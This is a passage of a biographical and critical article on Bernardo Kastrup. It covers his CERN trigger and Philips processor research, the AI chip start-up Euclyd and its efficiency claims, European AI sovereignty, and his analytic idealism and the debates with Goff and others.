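# Bernardo Kastrup: computer engineer, philosopher and director of the Essentia Foundation

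## Research at CERN and Philips, and the first doctorate

Bernardo Kastrup (born 21 October 1974 in Niterói, Brazil) is a Dutch computer engineer and philosopher. He finished a degree in electronic engineering at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 1997, and around the same time worked on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. By November 1998 he was designing processors at Philips Research in Eindhoven, and in 2001 he took a doctorate in computer engineering at the Eindhoven University of Technology. He co-founded the chip company Silicon Hive, which Intel bought in 2011, and worked as a strategist for the chip-equipment maker ASML. Since 2024 he has led Euclyd, which designs AI chips. He began publishing philosophy books in 2011 and took a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Radboud University Nijmegen in 2019. He also directs the Essentia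 Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that promotes the view that reality is mental. In his version of that view, analytic idealism, one universal consciousness is all that exists, and matter is how its activity appears to individual minds.

Short biographies of Kastrup tend to mention CERN and artificial intelligence. Readers can check both against the technical papers he worked on between 1997 and 2000.

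### The ATLAS trigger

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was still years from completion when Kastrup arrived. It sends bunches of protons through each other 40 million times a second. Nearly all the collisions repeat familiar physics, and no storage system could record every one. ATLAS, one of the LHC's two main experiments, therefore needs a trigger, a system that decides within microseconds to milliseconds which collisions to keep.

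Blair, Dawson and colleagues (1997), in *Options for the ATLAS Level-2 Trigger*, set out the numbers as the designers then saw them. A first level of special-purpose electronics would cut the 40 million crossings a second to below 100,000. At about one megabyte per event, that still left up to 100 gigabytes a second. Two further levels, running on general-purpose processors if possible, had to bring this down to about 100 full events a second, so roughly one crossing in 400,000 would survive. (The trigger that ATLAS ended up with is more generous. A talk at CERN (2023) put its final output at about 1,000 events a second.)

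Any data the trigger rejects is permanently lost. In *Old loves die hard*, a short memoir he wrote after a return visit to the laboratory, Kastrup (2018) recalls the thrill of meeting two conflicting demands. The system had to discard the vast majority of the data, but never data that showed the Higgs boson, which was still undiscovered.

His papers concern the second level, where a new event arrives about every 10 microseconds. No processor of the time could fully analyse an event that fast, so the plan was to examine only a small part of each one. The first level flags about five "regions of interest" in the detector per event, and the second level fetches data only from those regions.

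Seixas, Caloba and colleagues (1998) built a prototype of this level, described in *A Neural Online Triggering System Based on Parallel Processing*. Kastrup is the fourth of the paper's six authors. The prototype first reduces each region to a few physically meaningful numbers, a phase called feature extraction, and then combines the numbers from the different detectors in a global decision phase. Small neural networks handle the global decision and part of the feature extraction. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known examples.

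The feature-extraction network processes data from the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures how much energy particles deposit. It distinguishes electrons from jets, which are sprays of particles that can leave similar deposits. Each region of interest is an 11 by 11 grid of cells, giving 121 energy readings. Because feeding in all 121 would be slow, Seixas and colleagues divided the grid into sectors and added up the energy in each. The outermost cells receive little energy but are useful for separating electrons from jets, so they multiplied each sum by a weighting factor that could boost those cells' contribution, and trained these factors together with the network's weights. The weighted sums then went into a network with five hidden nodes (the units between input and output), which kept 97% of electrons while mistaking under 7.3% of jets for electrons.

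The global network is also small, with 96 connections. It takes 12 features from four detectors and passes them through six hidden nodes to four outputs, which give the probabilities that the particle is an electron, a muon, a pion or a jet. It correctly identified 97% of electrons, 98% of jets and 99% of muons, but the data included too few pions to calculate a score. All the data were simulated because the collider was not due to run until 2005. For every detector except the calorimeter, the group used stand-in programs that imitated conventional feature extraction without handling every constraint.

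The prototype ran on a parallel computer with 16 nodes, each pairing a transputer (a microprocessor with built-in links to neighbouring processors) with a signal-processing chip. It took 380 microseconds per event, 4.7 times faster than a single processor. This was about 2,600 events a second, while the trigger had to handle 100,000. At that rate, a working trigger would have needed about 38 of these machines in parallel, and more once the group added the preprocessing it was still developing.

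Running the neural networks took up little of the 380 microseconds. A node handling calorimeter data took more than 100 microseconds to receive the data and only 10 to run the network on them. Each extra switch along the route added about 1.7 microseconds. After measuring these delays, the group could rearrange the tasks and get the same throughput from 13 nodes.

The one part of the design that can be traced separately to Kastrup is the organisation of the processors. In *Study of the FEX Subfarm Concept with C40s and Digital Memory Channel*, a CERN note of April 1997, Bock, Hörtnagl and Kastrup examined the "subfarm", a group of processors that share the work of feature extraction. Seixas and colleagues adopted that concept, citing the note, and extended it to two connected groups, one for features and one for global decisions.

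The neural networks are harder to credit to Kastrup. *Sistema de Classificação Baseado em uma Máquina com processamento distribuído* (Anjos, 1997), a degree project by another of the six authors, presents both the 16-node implementation and the neural decision unit as Anjos's own work. Seixas, Caloba and colleagues (1997) had also described a prototype of the same kind, in a paper that does not list Kastrup as an author. He certainly belonged to a team that built a neural-network trigger, but the papers don't show how much of the neural part was his.

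In *Information for the media*, the official biography on his website, Kastrup says he "worked for" CERN as a scientist. There is good evidence that he worked at CERN, on a CERN experiment, but the papers do not show that CERN employed him. He calls the CERN job his "very first real job" and wrote in February 2018 that he had started over 21 years earlier, which means the beginning of 1997 at the latest, when he was 22. The February 1997 author list of Blair and colleagues sorts more than a hundred people by institution. Twelve are listed under CERN, while Kastrup and Seixas are under the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The 1998 paper gives Kastrup the same affiliation. This is consistent with his working at CERN, since large physics experiments draw most of their people from member universities and many of those people work on site.

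The Rio group continued the work without Kastrup. In the doctoral thesis *Online Trigger System for a High Event Rate Environment*, Anjos (2006) reported a detection algorithm that kept 97.6% of electrons, let through only 3.2% of jets, and ran in 125 microseconds in the experiment's real software. Researchers at CERN have since begun designing neural networks for the first-level hardware, which has far tighter time limits.

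Kastrup left for a career in corporate technology development before ATLAS was complete. He says that as a younger man he took subatomic particles to be literal little particles, but later came to see them as a "convenient fiction" that helps predict how nature behaves. He points out that physicists actually look at a histogram on a screen that matches what theory predicts for a particle. He doesn't hold this against CERN, whose experiments he considers neutral between physicalism (the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical) and his own idealism.

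### ConCISe at Philips

At Philips, Kastrup moved to reconfigurable computing, which uses hardware whose logic circuits can be rewired after manufacture to suit a program. An ordinary processor can run any program, but its instructions are fixed, and some are badly suited to the task. A chip designed for a single task is much faster at it but useless for anything else. A processor that includes a small area of rewirable logic might combine some of the flexibility of the first with some of the speed of the second.

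The patch helps most when a program manipulates individual bits. Processors handle data in words, typically of 32 bits at the time, and picking single bits out of a word takes extra work. The encryption algorithm A5, for example, has a step that combines four particular bits of a word into one. This step takes eight instructions on a standard MIPS processor, a common design of the period, but a circuit can do it with four wires and one logic gate.

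Kastrup wrote the paper *Automatic Hardware Synthesis for a Hybrid Reconfigurable CPU Featuring Philips CPLDs* alone in November 1998. In one example, nine instructions in a graphics program only reversed the order of the bytes in a word. His software translated them into a circuit with no logic, just input pins connected to output pins in a different order, and a signal crossed it in 11.5 nanoseconds. A short sequence with an addition and a subtraction was slower, taking 25 nanoseconds, and he left out multiplication and division because they were too demanding.

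Kastrup acknowledged that other researchers had put programmable logic inside a processor since at least 1994. He proposed doing it with parts already on the market, a MIPS processor and Philips's own CPLDs (complex programmable logic devices, a type of rewirable chip whose delays are easy to predict). Much of the software was still missing at this stage. He had a program that could turn a given block of instructions into a circuit, but not yet one that could find the blocks to convert.

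The project grew into a processor design called ConCISe, which works like this:

1. A standard compiler translates the program from the language C into MIPS instructions.
2. A detection program searches these for candidate blocks. A candidate is a run of arithmetic and logic instructions that takes at most two inputs, produces one output, and is simple enough for the rewirable logic to compute in a single pass.
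3. A profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, shows which candidates are worth turning into hardware.
4. A translator converts the chosen blocks into circuit descriptions, and Philips's design software turns those into a configuration for the logic.
5. A single new instruction, `rfui`, replaces each chosen block. It sends two values to the logic and stores what comes back.

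Four bits inside the new instruction select one of 16 functions. Rewiring the logic while a program runs halts the processor, so ConCISe packs all the functions a program needs into one configuration where it can, and the processor loads that once at the start. In this form the logic takes up about 2.5 square millimetres of silicon, roughly as much as eight kilobytes of cache (the small, fast memory next to the processor), so a chip designer would want to know which of the two is the better use of the space.

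The engineers tested the approach in simulations of DES, a widely used encryption standard from the 1970s. The detection program found 211 candidates, counting blocks nested inside larger ones. The engineers picked ten by hand with the help of the profiler, and all ten fitted into one configuration. With a one-kilobyte data cache, the speed-up was about 35%, meaning that the program needed about 74% of its original clock cycles. This was somewhat disappointing, since a simple count of instructions had suggested a 61% speed-up. DES often reads from lookup tables, and with so small a cache the processor spent about 30% of its time reloading data, a delay that custom instructions cannot shorten. With eight kilobytes of cache, the speed-up rose to 57% before levelling off. Beyond about four kilobytes, extra cache did not speed up the ordinary processor, so the rewirable logic was clearly a better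 use of silicon at that point.

DES gained the most among five algorithms. LOKI97, another cipher, gained only 9.5% with the one-kilobyte cache and 17% with a larger one. The hash function MD5 ran 26% faster, compared with the 9% gain expected from its instruction count. Replacing whole blocks with single instructions had made the program shorter, so more of it fitted into the instruction cache.

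Choosing blocks by hand would be impractical for a commercial product, because its programmers can't be expected to design circuits. Kastrup, Trum and colleagues (2000) solved this problem in *Compiling Applications for ConCISe* with a "smart assembler" that automatically selects which parts of a program should become hardware and generates the circuits. They reported speed-ups of as much as 50% on off-the-shelf encryption software, without changing how programmers work, and aimed for a design cheap enough for mass production. These results also come from simulators, not a manufactured chip.

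### The Eindhoven thesis and the AI label

Kastrup's 2001 doctoral thesis is titled *Automatic synthesis of reconfigurable instruction set accelerators*. An instruction-set accelerator is hardware that adds custom operations to a processor, so that frequent sequences of steps run as one. "Reconfigurable" means that these operations can change from program to program, and "automatic synthesis" means that software designs the circuits. The title describes ConCISe almost exactly, and Kastrup and his colleagues had already called ConCISe an "instruction set accelerator" in the title of a 1999 conference paper, so the thesis very probably grew out of the Philips project. It belonged to a recognised line of research. Barat, Deconinck and Lauwereins (2002) surveyed processors of this type and defined them as having an instruction set that is partly in fixed hardware and partly reconfigurable.

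Kastrup gives the subject of this doctorate as "reconfigurable computing, artificial intelligence", and the author biography in Scientific American's *Stories by Bernardo Kastrup, Henry P. Stapp and Menas C. Kafatos* lists "specializations" in both. Reconfigurable computing is clearly correct, but there is less evidence for artificial intelligence. The work at CERN did use neural networks, and using them for a decision of this kind in the late 1990s was serious applied work, but it came before the doctorate and his own share in it is uncertain. The thesis title is about processor design. The Philips papers are about compilers and logic circuits, and none of the methods they describe learn from data.

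Judging by his published work, Kastrup finished his doctorate at Eindhoven as a specialist in processors and compilers with some early experience of neural networks. The term "AI" could be stretched to cover software that chooses its own hardware, and it has been used more loosely than that.

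## Chip companies, from Silicon Hive to Euclyd

### Silicon Hive and ASML

Kastrup's first company, Silicon Hive, also came out of the electronics group Philips, where it began as an internal venture in Eindhoven in 2003. It designed parallel processors, which split a job among many units working at the same time, and the compilers and other tools needed to program them. Philips spun the company out in April 2007 with $10 million from investors, and Intel's investment arm led a further $7 million round in October 2008. According to The Register's *Intel buys Silicon Hive for SoC smarts* (2011), Intel then bought the company for an undisclosed sum.

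Accounts differ on who founded Silicon Hive. The Register names only Atul Sinha, who had handled business development for Philips Research and was chief executive from the start. The company called Sinha "founder and CEO" in a 2008 press release, AECCafe's *Silicon Hive Receives US$7M in New Funding From Intel Capital*. Closer to Truth's *Bernardo Kastrup*, a biography on the website of an American interview series, says Kastrup "co-founded" the company. An older biography, Chopra's *Bernardo Kastrup*, calls him the "founder" of a successful start-up that it doesn't name. "Co-founder" is probably right, since a short news item may well mention only the chief executive. But the evidence for it comes from Kastrup's own biographies, which don't describe his job there.

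He next worked for ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. Dispatches Europe's *Euclyd CEO Bernardo Kastrup*, an interview, says he worked there for 15 years and oversaw strategy and acquisitions, which he says meant constant contact with the board. 凤凰网's *哲学家造芯片！扬言能效比英伟达Vera Rubin高100倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes him as a director responsible for product strategy. Exact dates are harder to find, but counting back 15 years from Euclyd's founding in 2024 gives a start around 2009, which would mean he left Silicon Hive before Intel bought it.

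The Closer to Truth biography, from 2024 or later, also says he had recently started an AI hardware company called Syncthetics B.V., still in "stealth mode". That description would fit Euclyd before its public launch, so Syncthetics may be Euclyd's earlier name, but this is a guess.

### The founding and funding of Euclyd

Kastrup traces Euclyd to 2023, when he looked for a European company building chips for generative AI and found no serious attempt. In IO+'s *How a European dream could collide with harsh financial reality* (2025), he recalls looking for someone to blame, then deciding that people like him were the ones who could have done something. He did some of the early design work on a simulator in his attic at night.

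Kastrup and Sinha founded Euclyd in 2024 on the High Tech Campus in Eindhoven. Dispatches Europe lists three more co-founders: Gerard Egelmeers, Harm Peters and Ingolf Held, who used to run the chip company GrAI Matter Labs. Many of the engineers are Silicon Hive veterans. Kastrup says they were not difficult to poach, because Intel "is not doing great".

The first money came from people Kastrup knew. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML for a decade, heard his pitch and offered to invest at the end of the meeting. Other early backers were Federico Faggin, who co-designed the first commercial microprocessor at Intel, and Steven Schuurman, founder of the software company Elastic. IO+ (2025) also lists the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who shares Faggin and Kastrup's interest in consciousness. Kastrup says the early investors also helped decide what to build. He kept the company secret until he had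 evidence that the idea worked, because he considered losing friends' money more serious than losing a venture fund's, which is a normal business risk.

This early funding came to about €10 million. In April 2026 Euclyd was looking for at least €100 million more, and on 15 September it announced a round of over €200 million (Euclyd, 2026). *Euclyd raises €200 million for AI silicon* (Blackwood, 2026) names four lead investors: Samsung, Somerset Capital Partners, Innovation Industries and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. Smaller participants included the Brabant Development Agency and imec.xpand, a fund linked to the Belgian research centre imec. Wennink became chairman.

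Euclyd plans to sell complete racks to organisations that want to run AI securely on their own premises, and to license its designs to companies that want their own chips. Kastrup is less interested in consumer chatbots, which he says lose money on every query because the hardware is so inefficient. As of July 2026 the company was talking to four potential customers and hoped to supply two in 2027 and two in 2028.

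### Why inference uses so much energy

Euclyd's chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware computes weighted sums, as the small networks in the ATLAS prototype did, but today's larger models have hundreds of billions of weights.

The arithmetic is easy, but the weights sit in memory, and the hardware has to keep moving them to the processing cores. This takes energy and can leave the cores waiting for data. IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* (2026) identifies this traffic as a major drawback of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI today. In a typical GPU, the memory consists of several chips stacked on a base that connects them to the processor, so the data still has to travel a short distance.

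Kastrup attributes the GPU's inefficiency at AI to its original design for video games. Engineers later adapted it to AI, and he says it treats a neural network as a game with "a global variable space", a common pool of data that every part of the program can reach. Most of the traffic in a neural network is local, because each layer mainly needs its own weights and the previous layer's output. Kastrup considers a global pool just about the worst possible choice for efficiency.

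Euclyd is developing Craftwerk, a palm-sized package that is to contain 16,384 small processors and a terabyte of memory. The processors work on data in many places at once, so less of it has to travel to and from a distant memory. Each can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Euclyd designs the memory alongside the processors instead of buying standard stacks, and its planned bandwidth is 8,000 terabytes a second, according to *Silicon Hive veterans launch ultra-efficient AI infrastructure* (Roos, 2025). The team also avoids ready-made circuit blocks and standard connections, and Kastrup says the team knows what every gate and wire is doing.

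The processors remain programmable, so that they can keep up as AI models change. Kastrup had looked for a similar compromise with ConCISe at Philips.

Other companies are also working on the memory problem. *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a custom memory design that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, introduced in August 2026. Nvidia says the design frees up to 30% of a GPU's surface for more computing circuits. The start-up d-Matrix performs some of the calculations inside the memory. Euclyd's view of the problem is therefore fairly conventional by now, and the company is betting that starting from scratch will work better than improving existing designs.

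### The first chip and the planned rack

Samsung delivered Euclyd's first chips in the autumn of 2026. Within ten weeks, the engineers had a complete language model running in the laboratory on a system of several chips, Engineers Online reported on 2 December in *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026). Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total used 4.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Samsung made the chips with an 8-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Euclyd expects the figure to fall below 1 picojoule on a 2-nanometre process, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026).

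This was a real step forward, because until then the company had only simulations and plans to show. The working model is good evidence that the processor functions and that programmers can use it. It is much weaker evidence about the final product, because the test chip that Kastrup described in December 2025 has 64 processors, and a Craftwerk package needs 256 times as many, together with the custom memory. IO+ also doesn't report the language model's speed or total power consumption, which are needed to calculate how much energy the chips used per token.

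For the product itself, which should reach full production in 2028, there are only projections. Euclyd plans to put 32 packages into a rack that draws 125 kilowatts and produces 7.68 million tokens a second. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules a second, so the energy per token would be:

125,000 joules per second ÷ 7,680,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.016 joules per token

Euclyd says this is about 100 times better than leading competitors, which implies that they use around 1.6 joules per token.

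The projection assumes Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Each weight needs about one multiply-and-add, so 0.016 joules per token leaves just under 1 picojoule per operation. That has to cover everything in the rack, including memory and communication between chips. The first chip needed 4.1 picojoules for the multiply-and-add, and "below 1 picojoule" will be enough only if the actual figure is well below 1. Using less precise numbers would help, since they take less energy to process. The target looks possible but leaves little margin. Cooling will be demanding as well, because 125 kilowatts shared among 32 packages is nearly 4 kilowatts for each package, which is small enough to fit in a hand.

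The factor of 100 warrants more scepticism. Roos reported it in September 2025, when Euclyd had only a design, and the comparison then was with unnamed "leading alternatives". IO+ opens its December report by crediting the first chip with demonstrating it. By April 2026 Euclyd was claiming up to 100 times the efficiency of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation. Because the factor stayed the same when the competitor changed, it is best read as a target. Blackwood points out that buyers will also care about response times, software support and total cost, which only production hardware can settle.

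### European control of AI hardware

Kastrup also has a political motive. He told Dispatches Europe that AI could be "misused for the concentration of power over others", and that he is "so hot on European autonomy" because he wants European values to decide how Europe uses the technology. *Europe's last hope in the AI race*, his essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British philosophy organisation, gives the full argument. The values he names there include personal liberty, liberal democracy and the distribution of power, and he thinks Europe can protect them only if it controls how organisations deploy AI on its territory.

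Kastrup says many European industry leaders have accepted that AI chips will come from Asia and hope that homegrown models will be enough, which he thinks is a mistake. He argues that a model's values come mostly from its training and fine-tuning, much as a person's come more from education than from brain anatomy, so writing a European algorithm is "like prescribing brain surgery to address improper education". Training takes a great deal of computing power, and suppliers may one day refuse access to a continent that imports all of it. A shorter version of the essay, *Europe's sovereign AI future doesn't need cutting-edge chip manufacturing* (Kastrup, 2026), adds that Europe needs hardware it can audit, certify and trust.

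He then has to show that Europe could make such hardware. Its chip factories lag behind Asia's because they developed to serve carmakers, who want reliability and long product lives and care little about a chip's energy use. Asian factories served smartphone makers, for whom energy use matters a lot. Catching up would take decades and tens of billions of euros. Kastrup proposes to compensate with better chip design. If a chip is 100 times more efficient than a GPU, its makers can use an older European factory, lose part of that advantage and still compete. He would start with government, defence, finance and critical infrastructure, where volumes are small, price matters less and the data are most sensitive. IO+'s *Europe's last realistic chance in the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Europe can achieve sovereignty "across the entire value chain" before the end of the decade.

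The first half of Kastrup's argument is weaker than it looks, because people who want European models usually want Europeans to train them, as the French company Mistral does, and so can agree with everything he says about education. His point about access to computing power is better, but Euclyd's chips are for inference, and he says alignment depends on training and fine-tuning models on European hardware. If Euclyd succeeds, Europe could run AI on its own terms but still need Nvidia to train it.

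The plan to trade efficiency for older factories makes sense on Euclyd's own figures. Going from 2 nanometres back to 8 raises the energy per operation at least fourfold, so a hundredfold advantage would shrink to about 25-fold at most, which is still large. However, 8 nanometres is already advanced by European standards. CEPA's *Europe pursues new AI chip dream* notes that European demand comes mainly from carmakers and industry, which use 28- and 22-nanometre technology, and each step back reduces the advantage further. Three companies, none of them European, dominate production below 10 nanometres, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* One of them, Intel, cancelled a €30 billion plant in Germany in 2025, reportedly because of weak demand.

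Chip production also takes more than a factory. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* gives the example of Nexperia, which makes wafers in Europe but has them cut, packaged and tested in China. Packaging matters even more for Craftwerk, which has to join thousands of processors to custom memory. Kastrup points to imec's expertise in packaging and to chip development at CEA-Leti, a French research institute, but these research centres do not mass-produce chips. For now Euclyd depends on South Korea, where Samsung makes its chips and the design house ADTechnology prepares them for manufacture.

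Money and customers may be just as hard to find. IO+'s *Euclyd wants to raise €100 million and take on Nvidia* (2026) reported that European AI chip start-ups had raised about $800 million so far that year, against $4.7 billion for American ones. Fabrizio Del Maffeo of chip company Axelera AI complained that European governments are too conservative about buying from new companies. This is awkward for Kastrup, who has governments in mind as some of his first customers. Mistral is a more encouraging prospect. Timothée Lacroix, a Mistral executive, told a conference in June that it was too early for the company to design its own chip, but Fortune (2026) reported that Mistral would be open to using a great one from someone else.

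Kastrup insisted to Dispatches Europe that Europe has enough capital. But in December 2025, while raising money, he told IO+ that someone who spends other people's money has "fiduciary duties", and that these might force Euclyd to act in ways "not fully aligned with the dream" of a European AI industry. He said he could not guarantee that the dream would remain true.

The September round was a compromise. European funds supplied part of the money, but Samsung was a lead investor. 凤凰网 reports that Kastrup values Samsung's knowledge of memory even more than its capital, which is sensible because Euclyd's design depends on memory. It also means that one Asian company is now Euclyd's manufacturer, part-owner and partner in memory, the technology it most needs.

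After buying Eindhoven's Silicon Hive, Intel used the company's processor technology in camera systems for phones and laptops and kept a team on the city's High Tech Campus. In 2018 Intel partly shelved a plan to disband the team. It later closed the site, as Bits&Chips reported in *Intel quietly closes shop on High Tech Campus*, and 25 people lost their jobs.

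## The books, the second doctorate and analytic idealism

### How an engineer came to publish philosophy

Kastrup wrote philosophy for more than a decade while he worked in the chip industry. In his philosophy thesis, he says he did so because physicalism fails to account for experience, which he calls the only thing about reality that is simply given.

In *On changes of mind* (2020), Kastrup counts himself lucky that he never depended on publications for a living. He could wait to publish until his thoughts had "congealed" and survived years of self-criticism, so he says he won't change his views lightly. But he also had much less time for philosophy than a professional philosopher.

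He entered academia fairly late. In the spring of 2016 he visited psychiatry researchers at the University of Virginia, where Edward Kelly encouraged his work. A year later David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of explaining consciousness, gave him a place at a workshop on idealism in Shanghai. Kastrup then made his case for idealism in a series of journal articles. In *Introducing the Idea of the World* (2018), he says he doubted that reviewers would judge his work impartially, and that often they didn't, but he admits that their comments significantly improved several manuscripts.

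### The twelve books

The *Bernardo Kastrup Catalogue* from his publisher, Iff Books, lists eleven titles published between January 2011 and October 2024. A twelfth followed in August 2025, and he doesn't seem to have published a book in 2026.

The first three books are speculative and closer to spirituality than to academic philosophy. In *Rationalist Spirituality* (2011), Kastrup looks for a logical reason behind every aspect of existence and draws guidelines for living from it. In *Dreamed Up Reality* (2011), he starts from the popular idea that thoughts create reality and asks why, if so, life so rarely matches people's fantasies. His evidence includes insights from meditation. *Meaning in Absurdity* (2012), which the publisher lists under UFOs and parapsychology as well as metaphysics, is about a future in which humanity moves beyond logic.

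*Why Materialism Is Baloney* (2014) first fully states his mature view, that the body is in the mind, not the mind in the body. *Brief Peeks Beyond* (2015) applies this view to culture and the human condition in a series of essays, and *More Than Allegory* (2016) uses it to defend religious myth as compatible with reason.

Kastrup made his academic case for analytic idealism in *The Idea of the World* (2019), which collects ten journal articles. He then looked for predecessors. In *Decoding Schopenhauer's Metaphysics* (2020), he argues that supposed experts have misread the nineteenth-century philosopher and that Schopenhauer's ideas could help with quantum mechanics and the hard problem of consciousness. *Decoding Jung's Metaphysics* (2021) similarly examines the metaphysics of the psychologist Carl Jung, who hesitated to spell it out himself.

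*Science Ideated* (2021) gathers essays from Scientific American and other outlets, and predicts a shift from materialism to idealism. *Analytic Idealism in a Nutshell* (2024) is an introduction for readers with no background. It came out on 29 October 2024, though some bibliographies date it to 2025. The most recent book, *The Daimon and the Soul of the West* (2025), is mostly about how to live. In it, Kastrup writes that people's lives have never been about themselves, and that Westerners have lost touch with the impersonal forces that give them direction.

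Kastrup's remark about waiting until his ideas were ready fits his books from 2014 onwards, which keep the same central view. It is harder to reconcile with *Meaning in Absurdity*, because seven years after that book he was promising a "strictly analytic" case for idealism.

### The Radboud thesis

He made that promise in his second doctoral thesis, *Analytic Idealism* (2019), subtitled *A consciousness-only ontology* (an ontology is an account of what exists). Marc Slors supervised it at Radboud University with Léon de Bruin. The five-member manuscript committee included Bernard Carr of Queen Mary University of London and the philosopher Sam Coleman of the University of Hertfordshire. Kastrup defended the thesis on 29 April 2019.

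The dissertation consists mainly of five published papers, reprinted without changes of substance, with two more as appendices. Kastrup added an introduction and some concluding remarks. *The Idea of the World* had come out a month earlier, and its publisher's outline follows nearly the same order: the faults of physicalism, the idealist alternative, replies to objections, then evidence from neuroscience. The subjects of the two appendices, the psychological appeal of physicalism and the meaning of life under idealism, also appear at the end of the book. The book and the dissertation are largely the same work, so the doctorate adds an examination by philosophers more than new arguments.

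### Experience is the one thing given

Kastrup's argument starts from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experience, or there being something it is like to be a given thing. He says people know this directly and know everything else through it. Someone sitting on a chair knows directly how it looks and feels. The idea that the chair is made of matter, which would exist even without minds, is a theory that explains why the look and feel are so regular. Each step from experience into theory reduces confidence, he argues, so explaining mind in terms of matter means using something people know less well to explain something they know better.

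Kastrup compares physicalism to the view of the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that the universe is purely mathematical and that protons and stars are redundant "baggage". He expects most physicalists to find Tegmark's view absurd, because numbers have to be numbers of something. He thinks they make a similar mistake when they replace experience with matter that has no experiential qualities.

Several philosophers who commented on the original paper thought Kastrup was arguing that matter outside mind cannot exist, which wouldn't follow from people's certainty about their own experience. He replies that he was only comparing how confident people can be in different theories.

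That is a sensible reply, but the comparison also applies to his own theory, because nobody is directly acquainted with a universal consciousness either. His advantage is that he infers more of something everyone knows to exist, while physicalists infer a different kind of thing. Part of the argument also depends on Kastrup treating concreteness as a quality of experience, which makes anything non-mental abstract by definition.

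### Physicalism has not explained experience

Physics describes the world in quantities such as mass, charge and momentum. Kastrup argues that no list of quantities would let anyone deduce what it is like to see red, and that the hard problem of consciousness is therefore insoluble. Many philosophers agree that there is a gap between physical descriptions and experience. Some physicalists reply that the gap lies in how people think about brains and experiences, and that the two could still be the same thing.

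Kastrup has a further charge, that physicalism makes experience causally idle. If the equations of physics already account for every movement of the body, the painfulness of pain has nothing left to do, so evolution could not have favoured it. In *Further reply to Philip Goff* (2020), he supports this with an argument that Chalmers had set out on behalf of physicalists. It runs roughly as follows:

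1. Experiences have physical effects, as when pain makes someone's arm move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause also has a complete physical explanation.
3. If so, anything that has physical effects must itself be grounded in the physical.
4. Experiences are therefore grounded in the physical, and physicalism is true.

The argument does little to help Kastrup, because its first step is that experience has effects. Philip Goff, a philosopher who defends panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world), made much the same point in July 2020 in *Response to Bernardo Kastrup*, on his blog Conscience and Consciousness. He wrote that if a pain is identical to a brain state, and the brain state moves the arm, then the pain moves the arm. He suspected Kastrup of confusing identity with elimination, the much rarer view that experiences don't exist.

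Goff is right about the logic. Kastrup calls the identity a "silly word-game" because, he says, everyone knows that qualities are not quantities. He may be right to reject it, but then this objection to physicalism only restates the hard problem.

Kastrup also believes that physicalism conflicts with physics. He cites experiments on contextuality, which he takes to show that physical quantities have no definite existence before someone observes them. When he made a similar case in a 2018 Scientific American article, the physicist Sean Carroll described it on Twitter as a "bad article on quantum mechanics", and the science journalist Michael Moyer called it "voodoo".

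The science writer John Horgan found this "a bit harsh" in Scientific American's *A Super-Simple, Non-Quantum Theory of Eternal Consciousness*. Kastrup reminded him of the eminent physicist John Wheeler, who proposed that every particle owes its existence to yes-or-no answers obtained with measuring devices. Horgan disclosed that he and Kastrup were friends who disagreed about the nature of reality, and he had mocked theories that put mind at the centre of the cosmos as "neo-geocentrism".

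The tweets Horgan quotes contain no argument, but there is a good argument that quantum mechanics is at most compatible with idealism. The experiments limit which properties particles can have before a measurement, but an automatic detector can make a measurement with nobody watching. The mathematics is well established, but physicists still disagree about what it implies about reality, as Voices of VR's *Universal Mind & Quantum Mechanics* points out in introducing an interview with Kastrup. Several of the competing interpretations, including the many-worlds view that Carroll favours, give minds no special role.

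### One universal mind is a simpler starting point

Every theory of this kind has to start with something it doesn't explain, and Kastrup starts with a single universal consciousness. He treats everything else as patterns of activity in it, much as ripples are patterns in water. In *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), the central paper of the thesis, he claims that this view is simpler than physicalism and the main forms of panpsychism.

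Kastrup usually directs his criticism of panpsychism at the view that tiny conscious particles combine to make human minds. He objects that physics now treats particles as disturbances in fields that extend through space, not as separate things. He also thinks the idea of two private experiences merging into one makes no sense.

In *A conscious universe* (2020), Goff answers that some particle-based interpretations of physics still fit the evidence, and that panpsychists don't need particles anyway. They can be cosmopsychists, who hold that the universe as a whole is the one fundamental conscious subject. Goff was developing a version of this view. He thinks panpsychists differ from Kastrup mainly over whether the physical world is fundamental. Panpsychists think it is fundamental and consists of consciousness, while idealists think a further reality underlies it.

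Kastrup's idealism has a good case for being simpler than a theory with both mind and matter, but a much weaker one for being simpler than cosmopsychism. He needs only one kind of thing, consciousness, but the hidden thoughts of his universal mind must be orderly enough to produce every regularity that physicists find. A cosmopsychist also needs only consciousness, and can identify its structure with the structure physics already describes.

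### Dissociation accounts for separate minds

Kastrup holds that there is only one mind, so he has to explain why people can't read each other's thoughts. His answer is dissociation, the splitting of one mind into parts that can't access each other's experience. He told the podcaster Nick Jikomes that everyone knows mild forms of it, such as failing to remember something. In dissociative identity disorder (DID), once called multiple personality disorder, a patient seems to have several personalities, or "alters". Kastrup thinks every living organism is an alter of the universal consciousness.

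Kastrup, Adam Crabtree and Edward Kelly presented the clinical evidence in *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?* (Scientific American, 2018). They described a woman in Germany who had alters that claimed to be blind, along with others that did not. When one of the alters claiming blindness was in control, recordings of her brain lacked the activity normally associated with sight, although her eyes were open.

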